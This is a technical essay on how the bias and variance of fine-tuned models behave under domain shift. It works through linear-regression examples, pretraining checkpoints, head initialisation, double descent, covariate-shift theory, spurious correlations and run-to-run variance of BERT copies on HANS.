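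The second term can also grow on a new domain. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 training reviews contain one common word and nothing else, while the last contains only a rare word. The variance from label noise is $\sigma^2/999$ for the common word but $\sigma^2$ for the rare one, because the model learns about the rare word from a single noisy label. The formula omits variance from the choice of training inputs, which Neal and colleagues hold fixed. A fresh sample of reviews would span somewhat different directions and add to the variance.

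The same expression for $\hat w$ also gives the squared bias. The initial weights average to zero, so the trained weights averaged over runs have no component in the unspanned directions, and the squared bias is $(\theta^\top P_\perp x)^2$. The unspanned part of an input therefore contributes to both squared bias and variance.

### An example with two weights

Let the label be a score for how favorable a review is. The first feature is 1 if the review contains the word "great", and the second is 1 if it contains "sterile". All the training reviews are about gift cards, and all of them contain "great", lack "sterile" and have a score of 1. Every training input is therefore $(1,0)$. Training sets the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at its initial value, because the second weight's gradient is always zero.

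All runs predict 1 for another gift card review. A review of laboratory pipettes that contains both words has the input $(1,1)$, and the prediction is 1 plus the second weight's initial value. Runs that began with second weights of 0.7, −0.1 and −0.9 predict 1.7, 0.9 and 0.1. Over all possible runs, the variance of the prediction is 0.5, which matches the formula for $N=2$ and an unspanned part of length 1.

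Now suppose that "sterile" is worth one extra point in pipette reviews, so the correct score is 2. The runs predict 1 on average, which gives a squared bias of 1 and an expected squared error of 1.5. A smaller model with no second weight always predicts 1, so it has no variance and an expected squared error of 1.

The smaller model is biased because it can't use the second feature. The larger model is just as biased because the training data contains no information about how to use that feature. The extra weight therefore adds variance without reducing bias, whereas in the classical tradeoff higher variance comes with lower bias. If every run had started with a second weight of zero, the larger model would have made the same predictions as the smaller one, so the extra weight alone is not enough to cause the variance.

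### Pretraining turns scatter into shared error

Pretraining changes the starting point. Runs that begin from one downloaded checkpoint all begin with the same second weight, and that weight reflects other text in which the word "sterile" did occur. If the starting weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $C$, the expected error of a prediction, leaving aside noise in the test label, becomes

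$$\big((\mu-\theta)^\top P_\perp x\big)^2+(P_\perp x)^\top C\,(P_\perp x)+\sigma^2x^\top\Sigma^+x.$$

For a single checkpoint, $C$ is zero, so the middle term vanishes. Any mistake in the pretrained weights then becomes part of the first term, squared bias. The following table applies this to the pipette review, whose correct score is 2.

| Starting value of the second weight | Average prediction | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
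|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (smaller model) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random, mean 0, variance 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 in every run | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| −0.5 in every run | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Different pretraining runs, mean 0.8, variance 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

Good and bad checkpoints both remove the scatter among fine-tuned copies. A good one also removes nearly all the bias, but with a bad one, every copy makes the same large mistake, which an ensemble can't correct. In the last row, most of the error is pretraining variance, which someone who fine-tuned only one of those checkpoints couldn't see.

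Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, compared 278 small transformers that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data. The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and saw each city only as a code. They were then fine-tuned on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the out-of-domain test mixed the two groups.

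All 278 models had pretraining losses within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, their median accuracy on familiar combinations was 89%, but accuracy on mixed combinations ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with fourteen data orders each. For most of the seven, changing the data order produced much less spread than changing the pretraining run. In this setting, chance in pretraining matters more than chance in fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned model's out-of-domain behavior depends largely on its pretrained checkpoint.

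One of their control experiments resembles linear regression with a direction that the training inputs don't span. They pretrained some models on data with no statements relating a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, so little in the data determined where one group lay relative to the other. Across 30 fine-tuning runs from these models, accuracy on mixed combinations never exceeded 20%.

Another experiment suggests that models with similar outputs on familiar text can generalize differently because their internal activations differ. Yang and Park took two models that generalized poorly and trained them to imitate a good model's outputs on ordinary pretraining text. The poor models' accuracy on mixed combinations stayed at about 7%. When Yang and Park instead pulled the poor models' internal activations toward those of the good model, and kept doing so during fine-tuning, accuracy rose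 to 27% and 28%. Before any of this training, the models already agreed on 81% of next tokens in familiar text, much as the runs in the two-weight example agree on gift cards.

These results compare overall accuracy and don't separate bias from variance. Most of the models did badly on mixed combinations, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether they gave the same wrong angles or different ones. Yang and Park also scored each model at its best point during fine-tuning, which somewhat inflates all the scores. They then tested language models by fine-tuning the ten public pretraining runs of Pythia at each of two sizes on facts about invented people, cities and countries. On questions that required combining two facts, accuracy ranged across runs from 21% to 32% for the 160-million-parameter model and from 30% to 54% for the 410-million-parameter model. However, these questions test new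 combinations of facts rather than a new kind of text.

### A random head distorts good features

Even runs that share a checkpoint differ in the random initial weights of their new output layer, or *head*, which converts the model's features into a label. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that this small random layer can distort the pretrained features beneath it.

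They analyze a network with two linear layers, $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, where the matrix $B$ computes the pretrained features and $v$ is the head. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B\lVert XB^\top v-Y\rVert^2=2v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X.$$

If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $Xu=0$ and the gradient has no effect on $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features in the directions that the training inputs span and leaves them unchanged in directions perpendicular to those inputs. The head adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones.

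In the two-word example, if pretraining has found the perfect feature, $x_1+x_2$, which equals the correct score, the ideal head is $v=1$. The training inputs are again all $(1,0)$ with a score of 1. Training only the head gives $v=1$ and the correct prediction of 2 for the pipette review. In full fine-tuning, the model is $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, and both $v$ and $b_1$ change while $b_2$ stays at 1. With very small steps, $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ change by the same amount, so $v^2-b_1^2$ keeps its initial value. Training stops at $vb_1=1$, so the initial head determines the outcome.

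| Initial head | Final head $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Prediction for (1,0) | Prediction for (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 2.82 |
| −2 | −1.82 | −0.55 | 1 | −0.82 |

Widely different initial heads lead to widely different predictions for the pipette review, and this spread is fine-tuning variance. If the heads all start near zero, the predictions are nearly the same wrong value, 1.79, and the error is squared bias. Distortion can therefore produce either kind of error, and which one dominates depends on how the head is initialized.

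The general theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers both random heads and heads that start at zero. It gives a lower limit on the expected squared error $L_{\text{ood}}$ in the new domain:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\lambda}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\varepsilon\right).$$

$\varphi$ measures how far the initial head is from the ideal one, $\varepsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features, $k$ is the number of features and $w_\star$ contains the correct weights of the whole model. The factor $c$ is larger when the pretrained features rely more on unspanned directions, and $\lambda$ is the mean squared size of the new inputs in their weakest direction. The limit holds throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid it. Because $\varepsilon$ is subtracted, the limit is informative only when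 the pretrained features are good. When they are poor, the right-hand side is negative, and fine-tuning may well be the better choice because it can repair the features.

Kumar and colleagues then compared three methods on image classifiers, using six training sets and ten test sets from other sources or in other styles. The third method, their remedy, trains the head alone first and then fine-tunes the whole network.

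| Method | Average accuracy in distribution | Average accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Training the head alone | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better than training the head alone on familiar images and about 7 points worse on unfamiliar ones. Three of the ten test sets account for almost nine tenths of that 7-point average. The largest gap was on a shift from sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and the head alone 79.7%. Full fine-tuning did better on the two test sets that imitate their training data most closely, in one case by almost 10 points. It also did better on a set of animal photographs when Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained model. Both exceptions fit the theory, which requires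 good features and a large shift.

Training the head first helps because the features change little when the second stage starts with a head that already fits the training data. In the numerical example, the second stage then starts at $v=1$, the row of the table where nothing changes. Training the head first should also reduce variance between runs, because there is normally a single best head for fixed features, and every run will reach it. The experiments don't separate the two benefits. Most of the accuracies are averages over three runs, and Kumar and colleagues did not compare the runs' individual predictions.

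### From images to language models

Kumar and colleagues remark that training only the head works less well for language, and suggest tuning a prompt first. The two-step method still seems to carry over to language models. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tried it on RoBERTa-base with 13 text classification datasets, and report that it beat ordinary fine-tuning both in and out of distribution. They also found that it changed the features less. On RTE, the small entailment task, they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by training small matrices added to the pretrained weights. The feature vectors moved an average distance of 10.6 with a fresh head and 4.6 with a head trained beforehand.

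Tomihari and Sato give a second reason why the method works. Training the head alone on RTE increased the size of its weights about fortyfold. In their analysis, a training step changes the features in proportion to the size of the head, and this change in the features alters the model's output in proportion to the square of that size. With a large head, a small change in the features is therefore enough to correct the output.

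Their analysis relies on treating the transformer as linear near its pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is linear regression again, with the gradient $\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)$, which has one entry per parameter, in place of the list of features. In the BERT pruning study, fine-tuning used 21,600 reviews and three classes, so the training gradients span at most 64,800 of about 110 million dimensions. The gradient for a pipette review may still lie mostly within that span, because the review shares grammar and most of its words with reviews of gift cards. Under this approximation, any part of the gradient outside the span contributes nothing to the change that fine-tuning makes in the pretrained model's output.

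How good the approximation is depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base using LoRA with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, and compared its outputs with those of the linear version. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the distance between the two was 2.79 without the penalty and 1.71 with the strongest one, which also lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the distance fell from 1.47 to 1.06 and accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. On both datasets, more than half of the distance remained even when the penalty was strong enough to lower accuracy. The comparison used only the dataset that the model was fine-tuned on, and the approximation could be worse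 on unfamiliar text.

More specific evidence suggests that real networks depart from the linear account. In a two-layer linear network, features in unspanned directions don't change. When Kumar and colleagues measured the change in a real image network, the features of out-of-distribution photographs moved 89% as far as those of in-distribution ones. A deep network processes every input with the same weights, so an update made for one domain alters the features of others.

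The optimizer matters too. Developers usually fine-tune language models with AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, so its steps can leave the span of the training gradients. AdamW also includes weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero. In the two-weight example, enough weight decay would shrink the untouched second weight to zero in every run, removing the variance but leaving the bias.

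The linear formula has no term for the order of the training examples. If a linear model can fit its data exactly, gradient descent on one example at a time reaches the same solution in any order, provided that it converges. To extend their analysis to neural networks, Neal and colleagues have to assume that training always arrives at the same values for the weights that matter to the task, and they call their assumptions strong. Fine-tuned transformers do not always meet these assumptions. Most of the models that Yang and Park fine-tuned repeatedly performed about the same in every data order, but order made a substantial difference for those with middling accuracy (roughly 20% to 30%) on the mixed combinations.

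## Whether adding parameters raises or lowers variance under a shift

In the earlier two-weight example, the larger model had higher variance because its extra weight kept a random starting value. That example adds one weight to a tiny model, whereas a fine-tuned language model has thousands of parameters per training example. In most of the cases theorists have worked out, the variance of heavily over-parameterized models does not grow with size, contrary to the classical expectation. Variance does grow with size up to the interpolation threshold, where a change of domain can make the extra variance much larger.

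### The peak at the interpolation threshold

Consider first a model whose test inputs come from the same source as its training inputs. Let a linear regression have $N$ independent normal features of equal variance, $m$ training examples, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and weights that start at zero. On new inputs, the variance due to label noise is

$$\sigma^2\frac{N}{m-N-1}\ \text{ if } N<m-1,\qquad \sigma^2\frac{m}{N-m-1}\ \text{ if } N>m+1.$$

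With 1,000 examples and $\sigma^2=1$, this gives the following values.

| Features | 100 | 500 | 900 | 990 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.11 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 110 | 111 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

Variance increases as features are added up to 990, as classically expected. Beyond 1,010, every added feature lowers the variance, and a model with 10,000 features has no more variance than one with 100.

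The previous section's formula explains the peak. Label noise contributes $\sigma^2x^\top(X^\top X)^+x$ to the variance of a prediction, and this term is largest in directions where the training inputs vary, but only slightly. When there are about as many features as examples, the training inputs span nearly every direction, but they vary very little in some of them. Fitting a noisy label exactly can then require a very large weight in one of those directions, which distorts predictions for other inputs. With ten times as many features as examples, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, and small weights are enough to fit every label.

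Test error often follows the same pattern. It traces the classical U-shaped curve, peaks near the threshold and then falls again, which researchers call double descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the pattern largely to variance and notes that the second fall depends on which of the many exact fits training selects. Gradient descent from near zero selects the one with the smallest weights. The same work adds that double descent does not mean larger models always generalize better. One reason is that squared bias may be large even when variance is low. In the linear example with 10,000 features and 1,000 examples, the trained weights are on average only a tenth of the true ones.

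### Which randomness causes the peak

Linear regression is poorly suited to testing the effect of model size, because adding a parameter also adds an input feature, which changes the task. In *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Ben Adlam and Jeffrey Pennington avoid this problem by using random-feature regression. Their model is a network with one hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. The number of hidden units $H$ can grow while the inputs stay the same, and the threshold lies at $H=m$. They derive exact formulas for the limit in which the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units all grow in proportion.

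Let $P$ stand for the random first-layer weights and $D$ for the training data. For a prediction $h$ with total variance $V$, they define

$$V_P=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[h|P]\big),\qquad V_D=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[h|D]\big),\qquad V_{PD}=V-V_P-V_D.$$

$V_P$ is the variance between initializations after averaging over training sets, $V_D$ is the variance between training sets after averaging over initializations, and $V_{PD}$ is their interaction. Without regularization, only the interaction becomes infinite at the threshold. The law of total variance does not show this, because it assigns the whole interaction to whichever source one averages over first. The peak can therefore seem, wrongly, to come from initialization alone or from sampling alone.

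Splitting $D$ into training inputs and label noise shows that two interactions become infinite at the threshold, one between initialization and inputs and one among all three sources. Double descent can therefore occur even without label noise, although noise makes the peak worse. Squared bias stays finite there and never rises as hidden units are added.

These formulas also predict what an ensemble can do. Averaging over every combination of $k_P$ initializations and $k_D$ training sets leaves a variance of

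$$\frac{V_P}{k_P}+\frac{V_D}{k_D}+\frac{V_{PD}}{k_Pk_D}.$$

Suppose that near the threshold $V_P=1$, $V_D=2$ and $V_{PD}=97$. Averaging over ten initializations on a single training set reduces the variance from 100 to 11.8, and averaging over ten training sets with a single initialization reduces it to 10.9, so either method removes most of the peak. The choice matters more far from the threshold, where Adlam and Pennington find that new training sets usually help wide networks more than new initializations do. If the same is true of language models, an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds that share one training set leaves much of the variance.

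### The same model when the inputs change

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) extends the calculation to a new domain. Training inputs have $d$ dimensions and come from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ (which here describes the whole training domain, not one sample), while test inputs have covariance $\Sigma_*$. The correct answer is the same linear function, $\beta^\top x/\sqrt d$, in both domains, so this is a pure covariate shift. The training labels add noise to that function. Leaving aside noise in the test labels, the expected error on the new domain is again squared bias plus variance. The variance comes from the first-layer weights, the training inputs and the label noise, so it is the full run-to-run variance, including the choice of training sample, but there is no pretraining.

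They describe a shift by comparing the variance $\lambda_i$ of the training inputs along each of their principal directions with the variance $r_i$ of the test inputs along the same direction. A shift is harder if it moves variance into directions where the training inputs varied little. For example, suppose the training variance is 2 in a third of the directions and 0.5 in the rest, while the test variance is 1/3 in the first group and 4/3 in the second. The total variance is unchanged, but most of it now lies in the directions where the training data was least informative.

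In ordinary linear regression below the threshold, such a shift multiplies the variance by the average of $r_i/\lambda_i$, which is 1.83 here. With 1,000 examples, the shift adds 0.09 to the variance of a model with 100 features and 92 to that of a model with 990. Surplus parameters do explain out-of-domain failure in this regime, because adding parameters raises the variance and the new domain magnifies it.

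Past the threshold, the effect of extra parameters reverses. For random-feature regression without regularization, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that adding hidden units never increases variance on the new domain. Under a condition on the scale of the inputs, squared bias does not increase either, so total error cannot rise. If both domains have the same input scale, adding units also never widens the gap in error between a harder and an easier domain. Among these over-parameterized models, error on the new domain is a linear function of error on the old one, with a slope of at least 1 when the shift is hard.

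The random first layer affects predictions only through a measure of similarity between two inputs,

$$K(x,x')=\frac1H\sum_{j=1}^H a(w_j^\top x/\sqrt d)\,a(w_j^\top x'/\sqrt d),$$

where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$ and $a$ is the activation function. This is an average over hidden units, so the more units there are, the less it depends on which random weights they drew. The trained output weights are also the smallest that fit, so no random starting value survives in the unspanned directions, unlike in the two-weight example. However, the variance does not fall to zero. Even an infinitely wide model learns from one finite sample with noisy labels.

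The scale condition concerns the average slope of the activation function. Let $s$ and $s_*$ be the average variances of the training and test inputs. The result for squared bias requires

$$\xi=\left|\frac{\mathbb E[a'(z_*)]}{\mathbb E[a'(z)]}\right|\le1,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,s),\ z_*\sim\mathcal N(0,s_*).$$

Equal scales give $\xi=1$. The condition fails for a function that flattens out at large values, such as tanh, if the new inputs are smaller than the training inputs. Squared bias can then rise and fall as the network gains hidden units. The variance result does not need this condition. The condition holds for ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and for GELU, the activation function in BERT, because their average slope is 1/2 at every scale.

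A harder shift does not always increase variance, even in this model. In *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, the shorter version of the work, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington give an example with modest label noise where an easier shift lowers the squared bias and the total error but not always the variance. A drop in accuracy on a hard domain is therefore poor evidence of high variance without a direct measurement of the variance.

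In calculations by Tripuraneni and colleagues, error on the new domain never rises with model size if developers tune the regularization strength on that domain. Developers without target examples have to tune it on the training domain instead. The error then still peaks when the shift is hard, although no longer at the interpolation threshold, so over some range of sizes a larger model does worse on the new domain. The researchers suspect that this peak has a different origin from the usual one, so it may not be a variance effect.

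### Noise that does no harm until the inputs change

Some over-parameterized models fit every noisy training label exactly and still approach the best possible error on new inputs from the training distribution as the training set grows. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. It requires inputs with a few directions of large variance and very many of small variance. The model fits the label noise using the low-variance directions, so the noise has little effect on its predictions for new inputs from the same distribution.

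A new domain can break this arrangement. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study random-feature regression with ReLU when each new input is $x+\delta$, where the added $\delta$ is independent of $x$ and can be about as variable as $x$ itself. As the training set grows, the excess error (the error beyond that of the best model) vanishes on familiar inputs. On the worst allowed shift of strength $\tau$, it stays above a constant multiple of

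$$\sigma^2\tau\left(\frac dH+\frac{\sum_{\text{weak}}\lambda_j}{\sum_j\lambda_j}\right),$$

where the upper sum covers only the weak directions. The whole expression is proportional to the label noise $\sigma^2$, so it describes variance. Noise that did no harm on familiar inputs now changes the predictions.

Widening the network shrinks $d/H$ but does not change the other term. Ensembling models with different first layers and the same training data also shrinks only $d/H$, so it helps little once the network is very wide. This agrees with Adlam and Pennington's decomposition, in which averaging over initializations cannot remove noise that every model learned from the same labels.

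The theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions of fine-tuning. It needs at least $m^4$ input dimensions for $m$ training examples, or about $2\times10^{17}$ for the 21,600 reviews in the BERT pruning study. The simulations by Hao and colleagues also fall short, with 40 examples in 40 dimensions. Their loss on shifted inputs fell with more hidden units and with ensembling. But the label noise had a variance of only 0.000025, while one of the true functions had a squared slope of 1, so the loss that ensembling removed more likely came from the random first layer than from the label noise in the theorem.

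Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, analyze linear regression that fits its data exactly with the smallest possible weights, and do not require all the dimensions to grow in proportion. Let the inputs have $k$ strong directions, and let $R$ be the effective number of weak ones, which equals their actual number when they all have the same variance. If a new domain multiplies the variance of the strong directions by $\alpha$ and that of the weak ones by $\beta$, then, up to constant factors, the variance of the predictions due to label noise is

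$$V\approx\sigma^2\left(\alpha\frac km+\beta\frac mR\right).$$

One of their simulations has 60 examples and ten strong directions. With those numbers, equal weak directions and $\sigma^2=1$, the formula gives the following.

| Shift | 200 features | 2,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Strong directions doubled, weak ones cut to a tenth | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Strong directions cut to a tenth, weak ones doubled | 0.65 | 0.08 |

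Variance falls as features are added in every row. But the shift in the middle row reduces variance with 200 features and increases it with 2,000, because extra features reduce only the noise in the weak directions. The loss from a change of domain can therefore grow with the number of features even as variance on the new domain falls. Reporting only the gap between domains would wrongly make the larger model look more variable.

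In this formula, "larger" means more input features, not necessarily more parameters. Mallinar and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on 200 examples with 20 or 2,000 input dimensions and hidden layers of 512 or 2,048 units. The networks responded to shifts much as the linear theory predicts with 2,000 input dimensions, but not with 20. Quadrupling the width made no qualitative difference in either case. The classification head of BERT-base takes 768 features as input, far fewer than the number of training reviews in the BERT pruning study, so fine-tuning may resemble the low-dimensional case, where the linear theory predicts poorly.

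In *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the lowest worst-case error that any estimator can reach for given source and target covariances, and show that a suitably transformed version of the best source estimator attains it. The transformation adds some bias to reduce variance. Computing it requires the target covariance, which a developer could estimate from unlabeled target text, so the method belongs to domain adaptation. It doesn't help a developer choose the number of parameters when the target is unknown.

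### Larger models that learn the wrong feature

Over-parameterization can also be clearly harmful. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on data in which an irrelevant attribute correlates with the label. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, which is rare among the men. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. They gave extra weight to rare combinations of attribute and label during training and measured the error on the group where the classifier did worst.

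| Dataset | Best small model | Models that fit the training data exactly |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets. The Waterbirds classifier was a random-feature model much like the one Tripuraneni and colleagues studied, so model type does not explain why the results conflict.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by arguing that training favors solutions that memorize fewer examples. Suppose the background matches the label in 90% of 3,000 training examples. A model that relies on the background has to memorize the 300 exceptions. If the bird is hard to make out and misleads the model 16% of the time, a model that relies on the bird has to memorize about 480. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, so the solution with the smallest weights uses the background. A small model can't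 memorize the exceptions, so the extra weight they get in the training loss pushes it toward using the bird.

Two experiments support this account. In simulated data, when the misleading feature was replaced with pure noise, over-parameterized models had the lowest worst-group error. When the researchers discarded majority examples until all groups were the same size, larger models had lower average and worst-group error. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the data, and worst-group error fell to 15.1%.

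Sagawa and colleagues' figures show that squared bias rose, although their paper does not divide the error into bias and variance. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of training runs that misclassify example $i$. Zhong and colleagues treat the error rate as a squared error, which makes squared bias the average of $\varepsilon_i^2$ and variance the average of $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an error rate of $e$ includes a squared bias of at least $e^2$. If the CelebA figures are typical of repeated runs, the large models had a squared bias of at least 0.36 on the worst group, more than the small model's entire error of 0.256.

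The same argument applies to their main theorem. In a linear version of the problem, when the training data contain very few exceptions, a sufficiently over-parameterized classifier almost always misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while a small one misclassifies less than a quarter. Squared bias therefore rises from below 0.25 to at least about 0.44. Variance may have risen too, but an ensemble of the large models would still rely on the background.

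The crucial difference is that Tripuraneni and colleagues assume a shift in which the rule linking inputs to labels never changes, so a feature that helps in one domain means the same in the next. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, a water background suggests a waterbird in most of the training data but is misleading for every bird in the worst group. Similarly, the word "unpredictable" is usually praise in a film review but criticism in a car review. Copies of a classifier trained on film reviews would probably all treat it as praise, so they would agree with one another on car reviews and be wrong.

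### Transformers of different widths

Training a random-feature model leaves its first layer fixed, whereas pretraining and fine-tuning change every layer of a language model. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of width in networks that learn their features, including transformers trained on the text collections C4 and Wikitext-103. They scaled the initial weights and learning rates so that networks of all widths learned features at a comparable rate.

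The variance of the networks' outputs between random initializations was inversely proportional to width, so doubling the width halved it. An ensemble of narrow networks did better than one narrow network but worse than one wide network. Most of the extra error of narrow networks is therefore shared by networks trained from different initializations. The researchers call this shared error the bias of narrower width and define it as the gap between an ensemble and an infinitely wide network. It differs from the squared bias defined earlier, which also includes any error that the widest networks make.

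These measurements are evidence against the idea that large language models are especially variable. However, they cover only the variance due to initialization, and Vyas and colleagues tested no shifted domain. The language models were also trained on their text only once, whereas fine-tuning usually passes over a small labeled set several times. In an image experiment with repeated passes and wrong labels for half the examples, variance was much larger, and some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. Few annotated datasets are that noisy, but the result shows that width does not always help when a network memorizes bad labels.

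### When more parameters mean more variance

The classical expectation that adding parameters raises variance holds below the interpolation threshold. It holds most strongly just before the threshold, where variance is already large and a shift toward directions the training data covers poorly multiplies it. Full fine-tuning of BERT is normally far from that point, but someone who freezes BERT-base and fits an unregularized linear head to its 768 features could reach it with roughly 770 labeled examples. Regularizing the head or averaging heads trained on different samples should then help a good deal on new domains.

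Far beyond the threshold, extra parameters can still add variance if they keep starting values that differ between runs. In fine-tuned language models, those differences would come mostly from different pretraining runs. The theorems on width don't show how large this effect is, because they cover models whose first layer is random rather than pretrained.

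## How much fine-tuned language models differ from run to run

To measure run-to-run variance, researchers train the same model several times and compare the copies. Most repeat only the fine-tuning, which takes little compute, so they measure only fine-tuning variance. Few of these experiments include text from unseen domains, and few compare model sizes.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT-base on MNLI, varying only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The copies behaved similarly on MNLI's own development set, where two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 sentence pairs on average. All 100 copies were right about 6,526 of the pairs, and all 100 were wrong about 526.

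The subject-object pairs on which the copies differed so widely come from HANS, a test set that targets three shortcuts. The shortcuts are to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words, any unbroken string of its words, or any complete phrase or clause inside it. For each shortcut, HANS has five sentence patterns where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A model that relies on a shortcut answers "entails" every time, so it fails the second five patterns. Random guessing would be right half the time.

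Where the shortcuts work, every copy scored at least 93% on each of the three groups of patterns. The shortcuts fail on patterns such as the following.

| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
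| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 0% | 5% | 2% | 1 |

How much runs differ on unfamiliar text depends on the pattern being tested. Chance in fine-tuning makes a large difference on the first three patterns. On the last two, nearly every copy makes the same mistake, so fine-tuning variance is close to zero even though accuracy is very low.

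HANS is also an unusual kind of unseen domain. Its patterns were chosen to make particular shortcuts fail, and every example of a pattern poses the same problem. A 66-point spread on one such pattern can't be used to predict how much the copies would differ on, say, reviews of a new product category, which mix many small problems.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many equally good minima and that a flexible model such as BERT can end up in any of them, depending on small chance differences in training. This claim is similar to the one in the BERT pruning study, but here direct comparisons between runs support it. Training is usually called underspecified if several different solutions minimize its loss, a term taken from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The earlier model with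 two weights is a simple example, because it fits the gift card reviews equally well whatever its weight for "sterile" is.

### Two separate groups of solutions

In the two-weight model, the equally good solutions form a single line, and any point between two of them is also a solution. Fine-tuned copies of BERT are not always connected in this way. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took pairs of McCoy's copies with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, mixed the weights in varying proportions, and computed the loss $\mathcal L$ of each mixture on ordinary MNLI text. They define the height of the barrier between two copies as

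$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\sup_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[\mathcal L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\alpha\mathcal L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)\mathcal L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

For example, if two copies each have a loss of 0.5 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is 0.2.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five best and five worst copies on the HANS patterns where the word-overlap shortcut fails. The good copies were well connected to one another, as were the poor ones, but barriers separated the two groups, so they lie in separate basins of the loss. They then sorted the copies into two clusters using only barriers in the MNLI loss, and the clusters predicted accuracy on HANS. How sharply the loss rises around a solution, which some researchers associate with poor generalization, was a much weaker predictor. Copies fine-tuned to recognize duplicate questions on Quora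 formed similar clusters.

In linear regression the barrier is always zero, because squared error is a convex function of the weights. The linear account of fine-tuning can therefore explain how copies differ by keeping different starting values in directions the training data doesn't constrain, but it can't explain separate basins, so at least part of BERT's fine-tuning variance has another source.

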